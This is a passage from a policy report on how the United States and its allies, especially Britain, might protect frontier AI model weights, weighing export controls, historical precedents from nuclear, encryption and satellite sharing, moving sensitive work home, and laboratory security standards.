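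For the AUKUS exemption, Congress required the State Department to certify that Britain and Australia had export controls comparable to American ones. The department withheld certification in April 2024 and granted it that August.

Australia had to change its laws more. Its Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024 created three offenses, for giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside Australia, passing on Australian items from one foreign country to another, and helping foreigners abroad with military technology. The first resembles the American deemed-export rule. Parliament made exceptions for fundamental research and for citizens of about two dozen friendly countries, but researchers from other countries may now need a permit to work with controlled technology at an Australian company.

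Britain could cite its National Security Act 2023, which made it a crime to obtain or disclose protected information or trade secrets for a foreign power. Britain also issued an open license that lets its companies send many military items to approved users in the other two countries.

An ally that wanted similar treatment for model weights might have to copy American rules again. If the US government treated access to weights as a deemed export, it could expect Britain to restrict which foreigners may use them in London. British companies would then get American models more easily, but some of their employees would no longer be allowed to use them.

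It is hard to judge whether the AUKUS exemption works. The Australian government forecast that it would end license requirements for more than 70 percent of American ITAR exports to Australia, and the British government expected it to cover up to £500 million of British defense exports a year. Both figures are estimates of eligible trade made before companies had used the exemption, so they do not show how many transfers became faster. Critics in Washington and Canberra argued that the list of items excluded from the exemption covered much of the advanced technology that the partnership was supposed to share.

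An earlier attempt to remove license requirements gives reason for caution about the AUKUS exemption. In 2007 the United States signed treaties with Britain and Australia to let military items move without licenses among vetted companies and government sites, called the "Approved Community" in the UK government's text of the British treaty. The treaty with Britain took effect in 2012, but companies made little use of it. They had to mark and track every item, and many found it simpler to keep their existing licenses. The AUKUS exemption has fewer such requirements, so companies may use it more.

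### The nuclear precedent

Britain and the United States have shared a dangerous technology before, but their cooperation later broke down for more than a decade. Under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, President Roosevelt and Prime Minister Churchill combined their countries' atomic bomb projects. Each country agreed not to use the bomb against the other, and to get the other's consent before using it on anyone else or giving third countries information about it. British scientists moved to Los Alamos and other American sites.

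General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, did not have the British scientists vetted by the Americans, but accepted a British assurance that they had been cleared. One of them was Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who had become a British citizen and was passing secrets to the Soviet Union. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calls him perhaps the project's most important spy, but adds that several Americans spied too. Excluding the British would have stopped Fuchs but not the American spies.

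Congress ended nuclear cooperation with Britain when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which barred sharing nuclear weapons information with any foreign country. Most members did not know about the Quebec Agreement, because it was secret. In January 1947, British ministers decided to build their own bomb, partly from what their scientists remembered. Fuchs's confession in early 1950 helped end talks on restoring the partnership, and Britain tested its bomb in October 1952.

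Cooperation returned in steps, beginning in 1954, when Congress loosened the law. An agreement published by the UK government (1955) then allowed a limited exchange of atomic information and barred both governments from letting their security standards fall below those in force when it began. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 made Washington keener to pool resources, and in 1958 Congress allowed fuller cooperation with allies that had made "substantial progress" on atomic weapons. Britain qualified, having tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957.

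The United States and the United Kingdom signed the Mutual Defence Agreement in July 1958. It lets them exchange classified information to improve each other's "atomic weapon design, development, and fabrication capability," as quoted in Disarmament Diplomacy. They amended it in 2024 so that it no longer needs renewal every ten years.

The government that gives the information must still decide that cooperation will promote its own defense and security without unreasonable risk. The UK government's *UK Australia USA Agreement Exchange Naval Nuclear Propulsion Information* (2024) applies the same test to submarine reactors, but it provides that each country "may" share information that passes the test, where the 1958 agreement uses "will."

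The 1946 cut-off delayed the British bomb and made it more expensive but did not prevent it. Britain regained access once it had weapons knowledge of its own to trade. An ally that feared losing American AI models might decide to build its own, but the comparison has several weaknesses.

The most important difference between the bomb and frontier AI is cost. Britain could afford a bomb in 1947, though it was nearly bankrupt. *Sovereign by necessity?*, a draft paper by two University of Surrey researchers that has not been peer reviewed, argues that competing at the frontier of AI is much harder. It cites estimates that the cost of the largest training runs has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020, and that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI. Isambard-AI, Britain's main public AI supercomputer, draws about 5 megawatts, and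 a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

Governments owned the wartime secrets, whereas Google DeepMind's London researchers work for an American company. After 1946 the British scientists went home to work for a British state program. If Washington cut DeepMind's London researchers off from the company's models, they would have no British program of comparable size to join, though some might start companies or move to rivals.

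A stolen bomb design is useless without plutonium or enriched uranium, which take years to produce, whereas someone who steals model weights needs only enough chips to run them, and can rent those. This is a reason to be stricter with weights than the 1958 US-UK agreement is with bomb designs. But AI secrets lose their value faster. Britain waited 12 years for full nuclear cooperation, and a model would be worthless after that long.

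The Surrey paper suggests satellite navigation as another parallel. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. European governments paid for their own system, Galileo, although most of them were American allies. This parallel fits the users of AI models better than the nuclear case does, because those users depend on a service they do not control. It fits research laboratories less well, because their staff in London help build the product.

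### Four arrangements for AI

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, has the most complete plan for sharing frontier AI among allies. He proposes a partnership between the US government, allied governments and leading AI and chip companies to build giant computing clusters and train frontier models on them. His model is the program for the F-35 fighter, in which allies paid toward development in return for contracts and access to the aircraft, in tiers that depended on how much they contributed. (He also notes that the program became notorious for delays and overspending.)

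Allies would bring money, researchers, energy and chipmaking equipment but have little control. The clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would run their physical, cyber and personnel security. Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions and consult its partners, who could object or leave. He thinks they could threaten to start a project without the United States, but he calls this a second-best option and admits it would face serious problems.

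Under his plan, most users would reach the trained model over the internet. But once security was good enough, the partnership could transfer the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each member country, which could adapt the model and sell access to it. He compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations under inspection. An international AI agency could inspect the licensed organizations to prevent them from copying the weights.

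The plan offers less to a laboratory that already exists in London. Its researchers could help design a model, but the training runs would take place in the United States under American guards. Belfield does not explain what clearance the researchers would need to take part from Britain. He judges the partnership less secure than a purely American project and the least feasible of three options.

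*Sovereign by necessity?* proposes a more modest step, in which governments would negotiate guarantees of access to frontier models, similar to supply agreements in energy and defense. The producing country would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult allies in advance, exempt them where possible and offer a remedy if it cut them off. The paper also recommends that developers keep serving allied cyber agencies and operators of critical infrastructure when they withdraw a model from everyone else. These terms would have addressed many of the allies' complaints about the June 2026 order.

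There is a good case for such guarantees, but their strength depends on the allies' bargaining position. The paper cites Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chip factories as leverage. Britain has neither, so it might have to offer research talent, intelligence cooperation or security commitments. The paper also acknowledges a lesson of Europe's Galileo satellite navigation system, that nobody fully believes a promise of access from a country that can still cut it off. It advises governments to keep local copies of openly released models and enough computing power to run them.

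The guarantees would protect customers more than researchers. A British hospital could keep using a released model, but the guarantees would not let a London engineer open the weights of an unreleased one. The paper mentions Google DeepMind briefly, arguing that Britain "hosts no frontier laboratory" because an American company owns DeepMind and its best models are American products. This is right about ownership but overlooks the researchers and files in London, which a security regime has to deal with.

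Britain has a separate arrangement with Google DeepMind. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, published on December 11, 2025, promises the AI Security Institute priority technical access to the company's frontier models. The two sides will also exchange information about new capabilities and study how AI can protect British networks. The memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding, and it runs for 36 months. It does not cover the security of model weights, staff vetting or the protection of the London offices.

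The British technology ministry signed the memorandum with Google LLC in Mountain View, California. If BIS required a license before Google could show a model to foreigners, the company would have to obey, and the British government would have no contract to enforce. The memorandum could still be useful, because officials who regularly test a company's models would know early which ones might worry Washington and could ask for an exemption before an order arrived.

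The State Department launched Pax Silica, a US-led grouping, in December 2025. Its early members included Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia and Israel, and India joined in February 2026. The members signed a non-binding declaration on secure supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. They also promised to protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. The declaration sets no rules for how a member should guard a model, and it does not commit the United States to license exports to the others.

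| Arrangement | Status | Treatment of unclassified weights | Who would check security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's partnership | Proposal | Transfer to licensed organizations in member countries | American agencies at the clusters; possibly an international agency elsewhere |
| Access guarantees | Proposal | None; they cover access to models | Nobody specified |
| Britain and Google DeepMind | In effect, not binding | None | Nobody |
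| Pax Silica | In effect, not binding | No specific rules | Nobody specified |

### Who would certify unclassified weights

The classified system works because each government has an office that can vouch for its companies' security. The United States also sends teams to allied countries to examine how their governments protect American information. The teams belong to the National Disclosure Policy Committee, an interagency body that sets policy on which military secrets the United States may release to which countries. DCSA's *International Programs* lists work for the committee's survey team.

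No British office can give a similar assurance for unclassified weights. The AI Security Institute tests what models can do, which takes different skills from inspecting a server room. The National Cyber Security Centre and the National Protective Security Authority advise companies on networks, buildings and staff, and probably have the expertise to assess a laboratory. But developers can ignore their advice, and neither agency certifies that a laboratory meets SL3 or SL4. The Ministry of Defence inspects cleared sites, but only for the classified material they hold.

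The little-used 2007 treaty with Britain contains a possible solution. It covered unclassified military items as well as classified ones. To protect them once they left the reach of American export licenses, the two governments agreed that Britain would treat them all as official secrets. According to the UK government's *UK US Defense Trade Cooperation Treaty* (2020), every American item must be marked at least RESTRICTED when it arrives, whatever its original marking. British security regulations and the Official Secrets Act then apply to it.

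NATO and several US allies use RESTRICTED, a classification level below Confidential that the United States does not have. Its rules are fairly light. A new agreement could place model weights at this level, giving privately owned weights legal protection in Britain without the US government having to classify them. A developer's London office would need access controls, vetted staff and a secure network, but not the windowless rooms of a Top Secret site. Britain could inspect the office and send the US government an assurance each year.

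Protection at this level would not stop the most capable state attackers, so the agreement would need additional technical requirements for the newest models. It would also need rules for staff from third countries. The treaty marking permits release only to the American and British members of the approved community, and a similar marking on weights could exclude a French or Indian researcher who helped train the model. The screening exemptions in the EAR and ITAR would be a better basis for a research laboratory's rules on these staff.

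Models that American and British teams build together raise the question of who may share them further. The two governments faced this question in 1950 over military information. Under rules published by the US State Department, each could release its own information to any country but needed the other's consent to release anything of joint origin, with an exception for exchanges between Britain and Canada. The same rule might apply to jointly trained models. Google would then need British as well as American approval to send the weights to a data center in Abu Dhabi.

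Investigations would require the US and British governments to share more information. In a diplomatic note on an earlier ITAR change, published by the UK government, the two governments recognized that tracing a diverted item might require exchanging private data about individuals, and agreed to keep that data within government channels. If model weights leaked from London, American investigators would want the names and foreign contacts of everyone who had used them. An agreement could specify in advance what Britain would hand over, which would be quicker than negotiating data protection after a leak.

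The largest obstacle is that the United States has no binding standard for how its own developers must protect unclassified weights. A general security agreement requires each country to protect the other's information about as well as the other does, so an ally would have no American standard to match. British officials could certify that a London laboratory was as secure as its parent's headquarters in California, but for now that would only mean both followed the company's own rules.

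## Pressure to bring sensitive work back to the United States

If developers kept all their sensitive work in the United States, Washington would not need an ally to certify anything. Bringing the work back would also end most conflicts with host-country law. It might not make the work much safer, and the cost would depend heavily on what a developer had to move.

### What a developer could move

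Model weights are the easiest sensitive asset to bring back. If a model takes up 2 terabytes, a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry it from London to Oregon in about 27 minutes. The developer must then delete the copies left overseas, including backups and versions saved during training, and convince an inspector that none remain. For an unreleased model that only researchers use, this might take days. A released model is harder to withdraw because foreign customers use it all the time. The developer could serve them from Texas, but answers would take longer to arrive, and the developer would need enough spare chips in the United States to replace the ones abroad.

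A developer rarely needs to move a training run that has already started. It can finish the run and do the next one in the United States if it has a large enough cluster there. Otherwise it must build one or wait, so most of the cost of moving training is the cost of American computing capacity.

Research leadership is formally easy to transfer to the United States, since a company's board can change who decides what to train next. Google moved its research leadership from California to London in April 2023, when it merged Google Brain, its California-based research team, with DeepMind under DeepMind's London-based chief executive, Demis Hassabis. To bring that leadership back, Google would have to persuade Hassabis to move to the United States or put someone else in charge.

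Other researchers would take longest to move, because they need a visa as well as a reason to relocate. The L-1 visa, for transfers within a company, generally requires a year's employment abroad and expires after five or seven years, depending on the job. A researcher on an L-1 is also still a foreign person under export law, and would lose the screening exemption that may have covered her in London. A green card would solve that problem, but some applicants wait years for one.

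The times in this table are rough estimates.

| What moves | Time needed | Main cost | What stays exposed abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of an unreleased model | Days | Foreign researchers lose direct access | What those researchers already know |
| Serving of released models | Months or years | Replacement chips and power; slower answers | Little, if the developer deletes every copy |
| Training runs | One training cycle with spare capacity, years without | A new American cluster | Code and saved versions until deletion |
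| Research leadership | Weeks on paper | Leaders who refuse to move | Their knowledge |
| Research staff | A year or more | Visas, pay and resignations | The knowledge of everyone who stays behind |

### Where the pressure comes from

No US statute plainly lets the president order a private company to close a laboratory in London, but a license requirement could have much the same effect. BIS could send a developer a letter like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, limited to unreleased weights, and then refuse every application for the London office. Customers would not be affected, but the London researchers could no longer lawfully access the models they were hired to build.

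Chip licensing puts less pressure on developers to keep their work in the United States than it would have under the AI Diffusion Rule. That rule's requirement to keep a minimum share of computing power in the country is gone, and the November 2026 rule's exception for US-headquartered companies makes some foreign sites easier to build.

The government could also reward developers for choosing American sites. Institute for Progress (2025), a submission by a Washington think tank to the government's AI Action Plan, proposes "Special Compute Zones" for clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. Developers there would get faster permits and help financing power plants. In return, they would have to meet security requirements adapted from existing standards such as FedRAMP High. The think tank argues that a developer that pays on its own for protection against Chinese state hackers risks falling behind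 rivals that don't. Faster permits would compensate it for the expense, but only at American sites.

US tax law already favors research done in the United States, though for economic reasons. Since 2025, companies can deduct the cost of domestic research immediately but must spread the cost of foreign research over 15 years. If an American parent spends $100 million on research in London, it can deduct only about $3.3 million in the first year. At the 21 percent corporate rate, its tax bill that year is about $20 million higher than if it had done the work in California. It can deduct the rest in later years, and Britain offers its own research tax credit, so few companies would move a laboratory for this reason alone.

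Government customers can make a company relocate work quickly, but usually only a small part of it. In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems, supervised by American "digital escorts" who often lacked the skills to check the engineers' work. Within days, Microsoft announced that its China-based teams would no longer support those systems. An AI developer with a classified contract would face similar demands for the version of the model it supplies, but could keep the rest of its research overseas.

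### Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument for American clusters

The best-known argument for building at home comes from *Situational Awareness* by Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund focused on AI. He forecast that the largest training cluster would need about 1 gigawatt of power in 2026, 10 gigawatts in 2028 and 100 gigawatts in 2030. The last figure is more than a fifth of US electricity production. He expects clusters of this kind to produce AI that surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work and is decisive in military competition between states.

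In "The Clusters of Democracy," *Situational Awareness* argues that the national interest requires building AI computing clusters in the United States, not in Middle Eastern autocracies that offer cheap power. It warns that a host government could steal the model weights or seize the site once it understood their value, and that even an unspoken threat to do so would give that government influence. Aschenbrenner mainly blames permitting and utility regulation for the difficulty of building in the United States, and he thinks natural gas could supply the power.

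The "Lock Down the Labs" chapter of *Situational Awareness* treats protecting training methods as more urgent than protecting model weights. It estimates that better methods make computing power about three times as effective each year, so stealing two years of progress would help a rival as much as having a cluster ten times larger. It calls for researchers to work in rooms built for classified information, under intense vetting, and for data centers to have no connection to outside networks. Clusters that serve customers would need the same protection, which would rule out most rented data center space abroad.

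Developers object that such measures would slow them down. Aschenbrenner answers that the country is better off advancing at 90 percent of its current speed with its secrets safe than at full speed with everything stolen. This is persuasive if the alternative is losing everything, but less so if strict security would stop only some of the theft. The 10 percent slowdown is also an illustration that leaves out researchers who would resign. A company that lost a third of its senior researchers in a move would probably slow down by much more.

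Most of the measures could also be put in place in London. His argument about location concerns autocracies, and elsewhere he proposes a coalition of democracies that would include Britain because of DeepMind. The essay therefore makes a strong case against training frontier models in Abu Dhabi but only a weak one for closing a British laboratory.

Aschenbrenner's forecast that power, more than chips, would limit growth has held up well. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a May 2026 blog post by Dubach that checks the essay's predictions, notes that the industry later came to agree. Aschenbrenner's advice on location fared worse. OpenAI announced its Stargate program in January 2025 with a first site in Texas, but four months later President Trump announced the agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Phenomenal World (2026) describes the president's approach to the Gulf as transactional. The Saudis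 pledged to invest up to $1 trillion in the United States and secured the right to import 18,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips.

Aschenbrenner also predicted that American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026. Nobody outside the companies and intelligence services can say whether he was right, because an undetected theft would leave no public record.

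### American power and permits

A developer that moved its computing back to the United States would compete for electricity with everyone already building there, which could delay its data centers. Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that delay costs more than $500 million over a data center's life, or over 5 percent of the center's total value. At that cost, a company should be willing to pay at least twice the US price for power if it could open a year sooner.

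The United States and the UAE lead Carnegie's ranking of countries for data centers, largely because major projects move fastest there. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. The UAE would fall to fourth if war delayed its projects by a year and a half. This suggests that a rule requiring developers to bring sensitive work back to the United States could undermine itself, because the extra demand would lengthen the American delays that send developers abroad.

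Equipment is one cause of delay. Dubach reports that lead times for the largest gas turbines have reached six years and that manufacturers have sold their output through 2027. If OpenAI gave up its site in Abu Dhabi in December 2026 and ordered such a turbine for a replacement in Texas, a six-year lead time would mean delivery in late 2032. Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE to be ready almost five years before then. OpenAI could use smaller generators or find a site with power already available, but its competitors could do the same.

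The grid is also under strain. Data centers' use of grid power grew by 22 percent in 2025, according to an S&P Global figure cited by Dubach. That December, an auction for generating capacity left PJM, the largest US grid operator, about 6.6 gigawatts short of its reliability target for the year starting in June 2027.

Local opposition has grown too. Brookings reports that some counties already have moratoriums on new data centers and that bills for statewide moratoriums are advancing in some states with bipartisan support. Some governors want to tax data centers' energy use. Developers can avoid the wait for a grid connection by building power plants on site, which they do faster in the United States than in most other large economies. But those plants need the same scarce turbines.

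These limits apply to large clusters, but a security rule might also cover much smaller operations. Moving the weights of one unreleased model, or the experiments of a 50-person team, to the United States would use a tiny share of a developer's American capacity. Power shortages are therefore a weak argument against bringing home the most sensitive work, even though they are a good argument against bringing home all foreign computing.

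### Researchers who stay behind

Many AI researchers would be glad to work in the United States. *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot et al., 2021) surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading AI conferences and found that the United States was the most popular destination, followed by Britain. But the survey covered where researchers might go, and people who already live in London have often chosen it over California. They also often have working partners and children in school.

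An organization that forces its staff to relocate can lose most of them. In 2019 the Trump administration decided to move 328 Bureau of Land Management jobs from Washington to offices in the West. Only 41 employees moved, and the other 287 retired or found different work. AI companies could pay far more than a federal agency, so they would probably keep more of their staff, but their researchers also have better job offers elsewhere.

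Researchers who refused to move to the United States would pose a security risk, because they would know the company's methods and a rival could hire them once any contractual waiting period ended. A developer that closed its London office to protect its secrets might therefore expose more of them than a spy could have stolen. It could reduce this risk by keeping the office open for less sensitive work.

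Host governments would want to hire these people too. US developers' foreign laboratories have already trained the founders of local competitors, even without Washington ordering any to close. A former DeepMind researcher and two researchers from Meta's Paris laboratory started Mistral, France's leading AI developer, in 2023. If Washington forced a laboratory to close, a European government could recruit the whole team and would have a political reason to pay for it. When the United States cut off nuclear cooperation in 1946, Britain responded by building its own bomb, although a frontier model would cost it far more. Host laws that can block transfers of code and rights would also make it harder to move the work to the United States.

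The effect on allied goodwill is harder to estimate. The United States relies on allies for chipmaking equipment and intelligence, and to help enforce its chip controls. A government that had just lost a research center because of an American security order would have less reason to help, especially if it had tightened its own laws to try to keep the center.

### Encryption in the 1990s

Two earlier American industries faced strict export rules, and both show what companies and customers did to get around them.

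In the early 1990s, US law treated strong encryption software as a military item. The only versions companies could easily export were weak ones, typically with 40-bit keys, which allow about 1.1 trillion possible keys. Netscape made a web browser with 128-bit encryption for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message from the export version in eight days using spare time on his institution's computers.

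American companies responded by using foreign engineers. Sun Microsystems announced in May 1997 that it would sell encryption software from Elvis+, a Russian company in which it held a 10 percent stake. In 1998 Network Associates began selling a version of the encryption program PGP that a Swiss company had produced from published source code. RSA Data Security opened an Australian subsidiary in January 1999 and hired local programmers to write strong encryption for the world market. US rules barred Americans from helping with such products, so the companies had to keep their American engineers out of the work.

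Foreign competition also grew. A June 1999 survey by researchers at George Washington University and Network Associates counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 of them used strong encryption. Foreign companies would have made many of these products anyway, so the count does not measure the effect of the controls.

Estimates of what the encryption controls cost American companies varied widely. A computer industry group predicted that the companies would lose $30 billion to $60 billion in revenue by 2000. In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, estimated the loss at a few hundred million dollars a year or more. American software companies remained dominant throughout. The controls also served their purpose for a while, because millions of foreigners used encryption that US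 intelligence agencies could break. The government dropped most of the restrictions in January 2000.

An AI developer would find it harder to copy RSA's move to Australia. A few programmers with a published algorithm can write strong encryption, but a frontier model requires a huge number of advanced chips, which remain subject to US law wherever they are. RSA's move is a closer parallel for companies not yet founded, because a founder who expected Washington to recall any research an American company did abroad might incorporate in Paris and hire there from the start.

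### Satellites after 1999

Congress moved commercial communications satellites and their parts from Commerce Department licensing to the ITAR in March 1999, after investigations found that American manufacturers had given China technical help following failed launches. The change applied to exports to allies as well as China, so a European company that used even one American part needed the State Department's permission to sell or launch the finished satellite.

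The French manufacturer Alcatel, whose satellite business later became Thales Alenia Space, began offering satellites that it advertised as free of ITAR parts. A Chinese rocket launched one, Chinasat 6B, in July 2007. In 2013 the State Department reached an $8 million settlement with Aeroflex, an American supplier that had sold ITAR parts without the necessary licenses. Thales found that its supposedly unrestricted satellites contained some of these parts and stopped offering the product.

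How much business the American companies lost because of the ITAR is disputed.

| Estimate | Figure | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Market share, widely cited by critics of the rule | From an average of 83 percent before 1999 to about 50 percent by the mid-2000s | Attributes the whole decline to export rules |
| Aerospace Industries Association, 2012 | $21 billion in lost revenue from 1999 to 2009 | Comes from an industry group that wanted the rule changed |
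| US government survey of companies, 2007 | $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales from 2003 to 2006 | Relies on companies' own explanations for lost sales |

The survey figure comes to about $590 million a year, less than a third of the association's annual average. American manufacturers also faced lower demand after the telecommunications crash of 2001, and competition from European companies that had merged into stronger groups with government support. Customers typically ordered about 20 large commercial satellites a year, so a single order could shift market share by 5 percentage points. The ITAR probably cost American companies a good deal of business, but nobody has convincingly separated its effect from the other causes.

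The rule achieved its main aim of stopping American satellites from flying on Chinese rockets. Congress let the president loosen it in January 2013, and new rules took effect in November 2014. Most commercial communications satellites returned to Commerce Department control, and companies could send many of them to friendly countries under the STA license exception. Exports to China remained banned. A foreign satellite bound for China also stayed under US control if it contained any of the listed American parts, however small their share of its value.

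The 2014 reform is the more useful lesson for AI. After 15 years, the government concluded that it could keep satellites from China without applying the same restrictions to France. A repatriation rule for AI that treated London and Abu Dhabi alike would repeat the mistake that this reform corrected. Foreign customers could also respond as satellite buyers did, by choosing products with no American content. They have fewer alternatives, though, because Europe already had strong satellite manufacturers in 1999 but today has no AI developer as advanced as the American leaders.

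### Which theft routes a move would close

Moving sensitive work back to the United States takes away the host government's physical access to the servers and much of its legal power over them. It also leaves the developer with fewer sites to guard. These benefits are large when the data center is in a country that the US government does not fully trust.

Hackers can attack a server in Texas over the internet as easily as one in Norway, and moving the work to the United States doesn't change the supply chain. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which argues for a secured national program, warns that Chinese-made components could give attackers hidden access to American data centers. It says that moving those supply chains to the United States would take years, and that most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan.

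Moving sensitive work back to the United States would also leave it exposed to theft by insiders. Aschenbrenner's own examples of careless security include gossip at San Francisco parties and secrets that anyone could read through office windows. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* describes the March 2024 charges against Linwei Ding, a Google engineer in California. Prosecutors accused him of uploading more than 500 confidential files while secretly working for two Chinese companies, and of having a colleague scan his badge so that he appeared to be in the office. A San Francisco jury convicted him in January 2026.

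A more recent case has not yet come to trial. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), a criminal complaint accuses Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, of planting it and planning to place others. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

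Prosecutors alleged in October that a member of the Saudi royal family had tried several times to recruit Alfozan for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. In their filing, they left open whether Alfozan wanted to help a foreign government or his own business prospects, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* also reports an allegation that he uploaded some of the recordings to Dropbox.

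The case looked less like espionage by late November. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. They also said that one of his devices held 540 recordings, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and that his computer contained trade-secret material. He has pleaded not guilty to the only charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. On November 24 a judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond. His trial is due to begin on January 20, 2027, but his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

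The alleged conduct took place at the developer's American headquarters, where a repatriation rule would send more work. A nationality rule based on export law would not have stopped it either. UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody* relays a defense statement that Alfozan has had a green card since 2020, so he is not a foreign person under export law. The NISPOM's citizenship rule would have kept him out of classified meetings, but perhaps not for long, since he had a naturalization interview scheduled for November. The conference room had no security camera when somebody installed the device, and adding one would have cost less than moving an office.

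Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, cited the case as evidence of how far people will go to overtake the United States in AI. Asianet Newsable notes that he did not call it state-sponsored. The case does support one argument for working in the United States, that American authorities can act quickly there. The FBI arrested Alfozan nine days after the discovery. In London the company would have depended on British police, who have strong laws against spying, and in Abu Dhabi on a government that might itself be the suspect.

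### Moves so far

Developers have mostly responded to spying by tightening security at their existing offices. According to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles. Meta's Superintelligence Lab works in a California building that other employees cannot enter. Anthropic has recruited intelligence veterans to watch for threats among its staff, and it told investors that people keep applying for jobs there under false identities.

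Brookings' paper on overseas data centers mentions no frontier developer that has moved research or computing to the United States for security reasons, and Anthropic's promises to the government after the June 2026 order did not include moving any staff. New computing capacity has gone to both the United States and other countries, with large projects in Texas and the Gulf states.

The closest documented case is again Microsoft's, this time in China. In May 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had asked 700 to 800 employees there, mostly Chinese engineers working on cloud computing and AI, to consider transferring abroad as Washington tightened its technology controls. The move was optional, and Microsoft offered places in the United States, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand.

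## Dividing the work between sites

A developer that wants to keep its foreign offices can sort its files and staff by how much harm a leak would do, and move only the most sensitive work to the United States. Defense contractors, chipmakers and universities already divide their work this way. This costs less than moving whole teams, but someone has to decide what counts as sensitive and review that decision whenever the research changes direction.

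### Technology control plans

Companies usually record these decisions in a technology control plan, written procedures governing who may access controlled technology. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs* list six elements that the agency looks for: a commitment by management to follow export law, a physical security plan for rooms and equipment, an information security plan for files and networks, staff screening, staff training, and checks that the company is following its own plan.

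BIS asks for such a plan with every deemed-export application, according to its *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024). The plan must explain how the company will keep the technology from foreign colleagues whom the license does not cover. The application must also describe the employee's work precisely, and BIS warns that "for research purposes" is not specific enough. A factory engineer can meet that standard more easily than an AI researcher, who may not know what she will be working on in three months. If BIS approves the license, the employee certifies in writing that she understands its terms, and the company reports each year on any change in her job or immigration status.

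The ITAR largely let the company choose its exact security measures, according to the University of South Alabama's *Technology Control Plans Best Practices*. A developer with military work therefore has more freedom in writing its plan but less assurance that the plan is good enough.

In Just Security, Khawam and Schnabel propose adapting the plan to AI by logging what employees ask an unreleased model and what it answers, partly to deter misuse. The log would contain every controlled answer the model gave, so the plan would have to restrict who can read it.

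They would also vet employees according to their access. Most would undergo basic status checks, others would also answer questions about foreign contacts, and the few who can move weights or disable safeguards would undergo a clearance-style investigation. The US government already grades its own national security jobs this way. eCFR's *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements* requires agencies to place each job at one of three levels according to the damage the holder could do. For the most sensitive jobs, a laboratory would use the government's clearance criteria, which include foreign influence and financial vulnerability, and would keep checking employees after granting them access.

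Khawam and Schnabel prefer this to excluding foreigners because the industry depends on them. They cite an estimate that in 2023 roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. Reviewing individuals who do unclassified research also has a precedent. Under an Energy Department order, non-citizens at a national laboratory in California must pass a review before starting work on sensitive unclassified subjects, according to Berkeley Lab's *Sensitive Subjects*.

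Plans tend to fail when they get in the way of a deadline. CEP Magazine (2026) describes a company whose compliance team realized that a Russian engineer was using controlled semiconductor technology without a license. Under pressure from executives and the engineering team, the head of compliance let the engineer keep working while the company waited for a license. The company reported itself, but BIS still imposed a six-figure penalty, six years after the company hired the engineer. BIS tells exporters to stop a suspect transaction immediately and investigate. A laboratory would find that hard to do in the last week of an expensive training run, which is a good reason to have executives sign the plan before the run starts.

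### Staff and sites in the SL5 draft standard

BIS lets the company decide how strong its safeguards should be. The most detailed proposal for AI laboratories comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that includes security staff from the developers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of what a company would need to reach the top level of RAND's scale by 2028 or 2029. The standard is voluntary, and Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues expect to revise it heavily.

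The developer would do its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections, which could span several buildings, including remote offices, joined by encrypted links. Every computer on the network would be in a "Red Zone," a shielded and normally windowless room where nobody may bring a phone, camera or microphone. The weights would be further isolated in "Weight Enclaves," each occupying a single building. The draft forbids direct network links between enclaves, so a file as large as a full set of weights would have to be moved between them on encrypted drives.

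This design doesn't require the buildings to be in the United States, although the draft's example of a remote office is San Francisco. A Red Zone in London could use the same walls and encryption as one in California.

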